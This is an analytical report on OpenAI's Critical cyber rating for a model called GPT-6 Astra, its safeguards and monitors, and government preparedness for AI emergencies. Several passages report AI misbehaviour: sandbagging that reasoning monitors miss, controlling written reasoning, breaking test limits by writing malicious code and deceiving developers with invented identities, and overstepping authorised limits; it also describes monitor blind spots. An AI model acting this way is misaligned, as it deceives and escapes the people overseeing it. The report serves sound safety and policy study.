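| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once (run by Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

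The second row matters most for containment. Astra could break nearly half of the targets that resembled the first layer of OpenAI's containment, while the previous model could break one. A success in this test is not an escape, because OpenAI surrounds that kind of software with further layers.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also supplied the main evidence against the rating. In its tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The framework's first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts describe tests on only one browser and one operating system. The results may differ partly because Irregular tested Astra without internet access, while OpenAI gave it the web and a large team of helpers. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of Critical,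 but it chose the higher rating.

### What OpenAI put in place, and what it cost

OpenAI sold Astra to the public with most of its hacking ability blocked. In the company's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% for Astra under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

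Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because attackers had built the prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI also uses detectors that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity and can hold back an answer while another model checks it, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Four outside companies tried and failed to find a serious way around these safeguards, but OpenAI's own searches turned up new techniques for getting help with exploits, and the company put countermeasures in place.

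To limit harm that Astra might do by itself, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but they run alongside the agent, so it can do damage before they react. They also cannot automatically pause some API requests, because nothing links those requests into a single conversation.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) said that OpenAI's internal monitoring takes a fifth of the company's computing power. That is an overstatement, because OpenAI's 20% estimate applies only to the activity it monitors. If that activity took up half of the company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI has not published what share of its computing is monitored, and it says the overhead varies widely between jobs.

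OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the programming interface stops.

### A model that is harder to monitor

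OpenAI was relying more on monitors just as its models became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch. The monitors work best when a model writes out its reasoning honestly and at length, but Astra tends to write less and has much more control over what it writes.

In one test, a model must solve a problem while following an odd rule about its written reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In another case, OpenAI asked Astra to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a desk and then gave the right answer. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four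 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

Weak monitoring affects thresholds as well as safeguards. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which can also see the model's actions, caught almost none of them in either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities. Under the framework, testers respond to sandbagging by eliciting the ability in a way that overcomes it or by assuming the highest plausible score, but both are harder when they can't tell that the model is underperforming.

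These results came from models instructed to evade monitors, so they don't show that Astra would do so unprompted. Monitors with access to actions as well as reasoning did much better when the misbehaviour was conspicuous. In one set of sabotage tasks, a sensitive monitor with full access caught almost every attempt. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. The company wrote that it would not accept a further loss beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when a model crosses it.

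### How well Astra behaved

OpenAI's case for release therefore depended heavily on Astra's alignment, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. To test this, OpenAI took the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been taking before the Hugging Face break-in, and planted a tempting target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in about 55% of attempts at its highest effort, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test.

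AISI tempted Astra in a different way, by giving it very difficult simulated hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to the task, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs.

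AISI reported further results on 28 September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and it may attack only when it thinks nothing is real. Real systems could still be at risk, because models from other companies have attacked real systems that they mistook for simulations. Astra's suspicion also weakens the evidence from tests in which it behaved well. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in about half of its samples at maximum effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not strong evidence either way. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the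 card that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

These results also show a risk in learning from incidents. OpenAI had studied the July break-in closely, and Astra passed the test OpenAI modelled on it but did poorly on the test AISI modelled on other recent incidents.

### The September pause and the model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI stopped work again three weeks after the launch. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes this to the agent that had questioned a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume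 training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

This pause was broader than the one in August, though a small incident caused it and no model had crossed a new capability threshold. The monitoring and pausing rules OpenAI had adopted in August probably helped.

News outlets reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI withheld the model because of this behaviour, but the Critical threshold still mattered indirectly, since a model that oversteps its instructions is far more dangerous if it can also break into hardened systems. Shelving a nearly finished flagship was the most expensive safety decision in this sequence,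 and it is better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause.

### GPT-6.2 and the unfinished framework

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as the model for difficult projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Inc. Russia, citing the system card, reports that both are Critical in cybersecurity and that OpenAI tightened its limits on cyber requests.

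OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High when it released the model on 22 September. Eight weeks later, its everyday model had reached Critical, the level that had required emergency measures in August, and cost a quarter as much per token as Astra. On 23 November OpenAI added a third Critical model, a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary conversations in ChatGPT. All three depend on OpenAI's filters and monitors to keep the public from getting dangerous help, so a weakness common to those safeguards would now affect far more use than in September.

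GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating means the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of this level in September.

OpenAI was still using the old framework's name and levels in late November. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* quotes the company rating the 23 November model under "our Preparedness Framework". We can't tell from the name alone whether OpenAI had changed the text since August. By late November it had published separate guidance on training runs and on the stages between research and release, which covers much of what a Critical standard would need. But a reader has to piece together what OpenAI must do at Critical from several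 posts and a system card.

### Did the threshold work?

The threshold led OpenAI to take expensive new precautions. The company began monitoring all of Astra's tool use within days of the first warning, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required alignment tests before its own staff could use a new version widely. It acted while it was still unsure and told the public the next day. Without a written definition of Critical, its managers could have argued for weeks about whether Astra was dangerous enough to justify these precautions.

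The break-in partly explains OpenAI's response to Astra's Critical rating. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the escaped model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was already tightening its controls when Astra's results came in, and without the break-in the rating might have led to much less.

The threshold was less successful as a limit set in advance. OpenAI had nearly 16 months between writing the halt clause and needing it. The first High rating in February was an obvious early warning, and Claude Mythos Preview was another in April. OpenAI improved its safeguards against misuse with each release after February, which is largely why it could launch Astra so soon. It was less prepared for dangers during development, even though the 2025 framework required safeguards at that stage and named an attack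 on OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible catastrophe.

OpenAI could have written a first version of its standard in 2025 and revised it after the break-in. The 2025 framework already included the two dangers that the September standard addresses, malicious users and a misaligned model. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since what OpenAI learned from the break-in improved its August rules, and writing the standard earlier would have taken some staff time. But because it waited until August, OpenAI chose its own requirements while it had a finished product waiting, and outsiders have no earlier version to compare them with.

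The same halt clause still applies to biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has started preparing earlier for biology. When it rated GPT-6 Astra below Critical, it was already developing four detailed scenarios for that level and had convened 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders for two days to discuss likely bottlenecks and tests. For self-improvement, under the framework, OpenAI needs to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches High, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level in November.

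## What governments have prepared before a threshold is crossed

OpenAI wrote its public standard for Critical cyber models within about a month of needing one. Governments can rarely move that fast because they have to pass laws, hire staff and find money. They must therefore decide earlier than a company does, usually with less information. This worsens the evidence dilemma for them. Bengio and colleagues warn that officials who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

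### Waiting for evidence, or deciding what would count

In 2024 this dilemma became a fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Academics, executives and politicians called for "evidence-based policy", and many of them meant that lawmakers should not regulate catastrophic risks until someone had shown that the risks were real. They had a point, because no model had helped an amateur build a biological weapon, and rules for unseen dangers can be wrong, as Anthropic's first threshold for self-copying models was.

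Transformer objected at the time that nobody should want this kind of evidence, because it would consist of a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, also said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But some of the researchers calling for evidence-based policy had proposed a blueprint that matched conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Such a blueprint is an if-then commitment by a government, and it satisfies the demand for evidence because no restriction takes effect until its condition is met.

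Companies could write the conditions voluntarily, governments could require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer preferred the second option, which SB 1047 would have taken, because companies under competitive pressure ignore promises that nobody enforces, and officials did not yet know enough about dangerous abilities to put particular thresholds into law. The law may also come too late if legislators wait until a model crosses a tripwire to start work and then need another 24 months. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it would increase 64-fold in that time.

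Waiting also doesn't produce evidence by itself. Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues in a white paper on AI and cyberattacks that the most important gap in governance is the lack of evidence on actual misuse. For three years, most effort has gone into evaluations, thresholds and pre-release tests. The Forum thinks officials can now assume that attackers use AI, and should find out how much it adds to what attackers can do. A government that prefers to learn from experience therefore also needs to prepare, by setting up a way to collect this evidence.

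There is also little evidence on how well legal and policy remedies would work. Because of this uncertainty, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. Expert opinion is a reasonable place to start, but it cannot show that a law prevented anything.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has written the if-then idea into its regulation in unusual detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can do this. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

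Suppose a developer's best model can find flaws in ordinary software but cannot break into hardened systems. Under the safety chapter, the developer first identifies the risks it has to manage. Offensive hacking is one of four that every signatory must consider, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer then divides each risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model can do. For hacking, that might be the ability to break into hardened systems without help.

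Next, the developer outlines the safeguards that a model in the higher tier would need and estimates when it expects to have such a model. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. During development it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation, and it completes a full assessment before release. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. If it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must address this before continuing.

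On paper, this addresses the weakness in OpenAI's halt clause, which named a Critical level without saying what safeguards that level would require. OpenAI had signed the Code and may have told the Commission more than it told the public, since signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps reduce the risk. Outsiders therefore can't judge how seriously companies have taken this step.

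The required estimate is the most useful part for planning. A developer that has to estimate when it will reach its next tier can compare that date with the time its safeguards will take. But the developer makes its own estimate, and a late date lets it put off spending on safeguards. Even forecasters with nothing to gain have done badly at this, as in the virology forecasts of 2025. The estimate would be more useful if the Commission later compared each company's dates with what happened.

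The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines leave little time to work out what went wrong, so the developer sends a first report and adds to it later.

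### California and New York

California returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and then follow it, which is Transformer's middle course of legally enforcing commitments that companies choose themselves. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

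New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026) reports that developers had to start registering in November.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer, within the Code's rules | The developer | The developer |
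| Must the developer forecast when it will reach the next one? | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position on 4 December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 | In force | Main duties begin in January 2027 |

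A company with annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in Europe, but a single violation in California would cost it less than ten minutes' turnover. A fine that small works mainly by embarrassing the company. New York's main duties do not take effect until January, and the European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to credit either with changing what companies do.

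The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the American laws. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose it. California's definition of a reportable incident covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. A government that hoped to act before people died would want to hear about such a near miss. The EU's Code does count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage.

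Another gap concerns AI that speeds up AI research. CSET found in early 2026 that the new transparency laws do not focus on signs of such automation, so the public depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures from companies. The US government partly addressed this gap in January 2024, when it used the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry, to gather facts about frontier development confidentially. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

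Bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. It would also require them to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.

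### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Officials learn through laws of this kind that something has happened, but somebody then has to respond. Emergency planning appeals even to people who dislike regulation, because it requires little of companies until there is an emergency. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, argued that the Trump administration's preference for innovation over restrictive rules does not remove the need to prepare. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

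*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and handle three emergencies: a company loses control of an AI system that is speeding up its own development, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The researchers wrote a detailed scenario for each, then listed what officials could do and where they would struggle. They did not test the scenarios with officials.

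The story about losing control has held up in some respects. In it, a company's previous model had sped up its AI research two- or threefold, and early estimates suggest the new one will speed it up tenfold. The new model can find flaws in the software that contains it. It also recognises when it is being tested, so its evaluators cannot tell whether it is planning to deceive them. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

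Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, several of which deal with that last problem. They called for regular interviews of AI company employees by a government agency, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and government inspectors based at the companies, as in nuclear power. They also recommended an emergency preparedness unit, written plans that specify what would trigger them, and regular drills. At the time, the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. Two years later, Fist and colleagues were still recommending that the government place staff inside the companies.

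*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It also warned that firewalls and malware detection may not contain a capable system, especially if it has gained substantial resources before anyone notices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) criticised research on the subject for focusing almost entirely on prevention. It separated incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A government can plan a response to the first kind, but it has to prepare for the second before the incident begins, by reducing what a rogue system could attack.

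#### A cyberattack with no known attacker

Tabletop exercises confront participants with such problems. RAND says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations, and it has published detailed results from several series.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours, needed no preparation, and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. They learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they found out that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

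The participants struggled to determine who was behind the attack. They thought the United States should prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, if China was responsible, but work with China immediately to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. These responses were hard to combine, and choosing wrongly could have been disastrous. Some participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

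Participants also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines but did not know which ones they were, or whether the government could switch them off. Companies own most of these machines, many may be imported, and a remote shutdown switch may not work on one that an attacker already controls. Participants concluded that the United States had neither the plan nor the capabilities to do this. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and several pointed out that most people who could do so work for AI companies.

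The scenario gives its AI agents abilities that no known system has shown, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems could not cause this kind of loss of control. The attribution problem proved realistic, though, since neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first who was behind the July 2026 break-in.

#### Ministers with a national champion to protect

For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a crisis exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members each time. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed and funded, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so any influence the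 ministers had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis. They had no assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks, and acting against that developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. Negotiations with allies were too slow to help during the crisis.

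Participants asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance, the government equivalent of a company's capability thresholds. A company's threshold usually concerns what a model can do in a test. A government also needs thresholds for what is happening in the world, such as how many hospitals have lost the use of their computers, and it can set these without predicting which model will cause the harm.

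Priorities were different for a biological threat. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. These systems would also detect natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat never came. Canada has also held an exercise. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

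These exercises are good at showing that a plan is missing, since experienced people can't use a plan that does not exist. They are much less useful for showing which plan would work, because the organisers write the scenario and brief the players, and nobody has to reach a real power company. In the Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and most of the rest were analysts. Groups in different countries asked for some of the same things, above all independent technical expertise, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because RAND took part in most of the studies. A drill that tested an actual hotline or shutdown procedure would be more informative.

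### Twenty-three things to do first

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues thought the letter was too vague to act on. They accepted that companies were making rapid progress towards automating AI research, but were unsure how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. They made 23 recommendations that are meant to be worth carrying out despite this uncertainty.

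One proposal sets five criteria for measures to prepare for dangerous AI capabilities. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI more than necessary. It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, in case the danger never appears. It should not systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries, and it should not create regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse. The criteria try to avoid the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, by favoring measures that nobody will much regret.

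Funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, is probably the best example of early preparation, since the government would still gain a competent testing laboratory if AI progress slowed. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, and the institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184. That minimum is less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised the partners in Project Glasswing. Fist and colleagues care even more about CAISI's independence, and want it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff in the companies.

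Several recommendations are for technology that does not yet exist in usable form. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying without exposing its own secrets. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to develop verification methods, with test sites, prizes and eventually a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify. This work has a long lead time and would be useless unless it started well before negotiations.

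I'm less convinced that the whole list is low-regret. Seven of the 23 recommendations are meant to extend America's lead, for example by tightening chip controls or ensuring the country can build and power enough data centres. The reasoning is that a larger lead would allow more time to manage risks. But somebody who thinks the race is the main danger would regret speeding it up, and the Chinese government is unlikely to see chip controls as a neutral precaution.

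The pacing proposal is itself an if-then commitment. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. Fist and colleagues do not say where the thresholds should be. They also want the law to require companies to publish information only about risk management, which would let companies withhold most data on how far they have automated their research. The government could then have no reliable way of knowing when a company had crossed a threshold, unless CAISI's staff inside the companies could tell it.

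### A post-mortem written in advance

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of an AI-assisted terrorist attack, which imagines that the attack has happened and works back to its likely causes. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The researchers considered attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some frontier AI laws, including California's, also use.

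In the pre-mortem, Casper predicts the kind of model involved but not a date, though he thinks credible risks could arise within months or a year or two, if they are not here already. He expects either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. A developer that controls access to its model can filter dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and monitor conversations and users. Casper considers these measures very strong, though imperfect, when a company uses all of them. With an open-weight model, someone can train away the refusals for at most a few thousand dollars. Casper says a search of Hugging Face returns about 15,000 models that people have already modified this way.

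If Casper is right, governments are looking at only part of the problem when they concentrate on the most advanced companies. An attack may involve a model that was at the frontier six months earlier, or one from a company that skipped some precautions. However, terrorists have generally preferred cheap and reliable weapons, and there is still little evidence that AI has made them much more capable. Casper acknowledges more uncertainty about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident so far. He finds the evidence on hacking much more convincing.

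Casper also hopes the study will speed up an informed discussion after an attack, so that governments can prevent a second one if they fail to prevent the first. A legislature under pressure will probably use whatever analysis is available, so it is better if somebody has written it calmly before the attack.

### What exists, and what governments have only announced

Testing is the strongest capacity governments have built so far. AISI and CAISI have examined leading models, and AISI's work on Mythos Preview and Astra produced findings that the companies' own tests had missed or could not settle. Fist and colleagues mention a US programme that gives the government 30 days of early access to new models, in effect a short adaptation buffer.

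The agreements of September 2026 are much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still find things that a company would rather not know, but the accord sets no consequence for a company that ignores the auditor.

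Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments used different names for the talks, which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. A working channel would address the worst moment in the Robot Insurgency exercise, when the players could not tell whether to fight China or ask for its help. But an American president who hears from Beijing that a rogue AI is responsible has to decide whether to believe it, and that requires shared technical evidence and people on both sides who already know each other. Fist and colleagues suggest using the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance, which would at least give those people a reason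 to meet.

Binding federal law depends on Congress, where Democrats won large majorities in November. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts them at 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. An AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to support it, which he thinks is probably achievable. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects Congress to work around the veto at first, such as by holding hearings or putting money for CAISI into a budget bill that the president can't easily refuse.

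Wiblin wants much stricter rules than Fist and colleagues do, but both worry that a government that has not prepared will respond badly to a crisis. Wiblin expects another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in, to make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. The legislators who then take up the subject will know less about it than today's specialists, and the public may want AI companies punished. Fist and colleagues fear a crude response, such as a ban on new data centres. Wiblin advises drafting good legislation now, while people have time to think. Nobody knows what form the shock will take, so drafters would have to write for several possibilities and accept that most drafts will never be used.

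## Limits tied to a general measure of ability: the proposals of late 2026

A threshold that names an ability can cover only a danger that somebody has thought of. Developers wrote thresholds for biological weapons and hacking because people had worried about both for years. If the next model is dangerous in a field that nobody tests, it won't trigger any safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous. Developers would agree on a general measure of how capable their models are, and stop at a set score until they could show that they could still monitor what the models do.

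### Measuring how well a model predicts text

The measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers then turn the resulting base model into a product with further training, called post-training.

Cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually come next. For a text of N tokens it is

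L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is e^L. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a text begins "The kettle is" and continues "on the stove". A model gives "on" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8 and "stove" 0.25. The three surprises are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gave "stove" a probability of 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.54.

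A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Working out what a program is for helps it predict the next line of code, and following a proof's argument helps it predict the last line. A single score for text prediction might therefore reflect many abilities at once, including some that nobody has named.

### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

In an essay OpenAI published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's log-perplexity scores going back to GPT-3.5. Developers normally keep such figures secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured the scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of the models' training.

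| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

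The middle column is e^−L, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Small differences in L add up over a long text. On a passage of 100 tokens, a model with an L of 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times the probability that a model with an L of 0.91 does.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would come with which score. He expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests.

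This admission is the best argument for a general limit. OpenAI tests its models in great detail, but its chief scientist is not confident that the tests cover whatever comes next.

### The proposed limit

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit in the same way. This is still an if-then commitment, but the trigger is a score rather than a dangerous ability.

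A score is practical because a developer can calculate it repeatedly during pretraining, before the model has any tools or users. Loss also tends to fall fairly smoothly, so a developer could anticipate reaching a limit even if the abilities beyond it appear suddenly. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether abilities do appear suddenly.

Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because AI may soon improve pretraining. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and he thinks models could find many more such ideas as early as 2027, much as they suddenly began solving mathematics problems. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

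On 30 November, OpenAI followed the essay with a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. The first is to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the test for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

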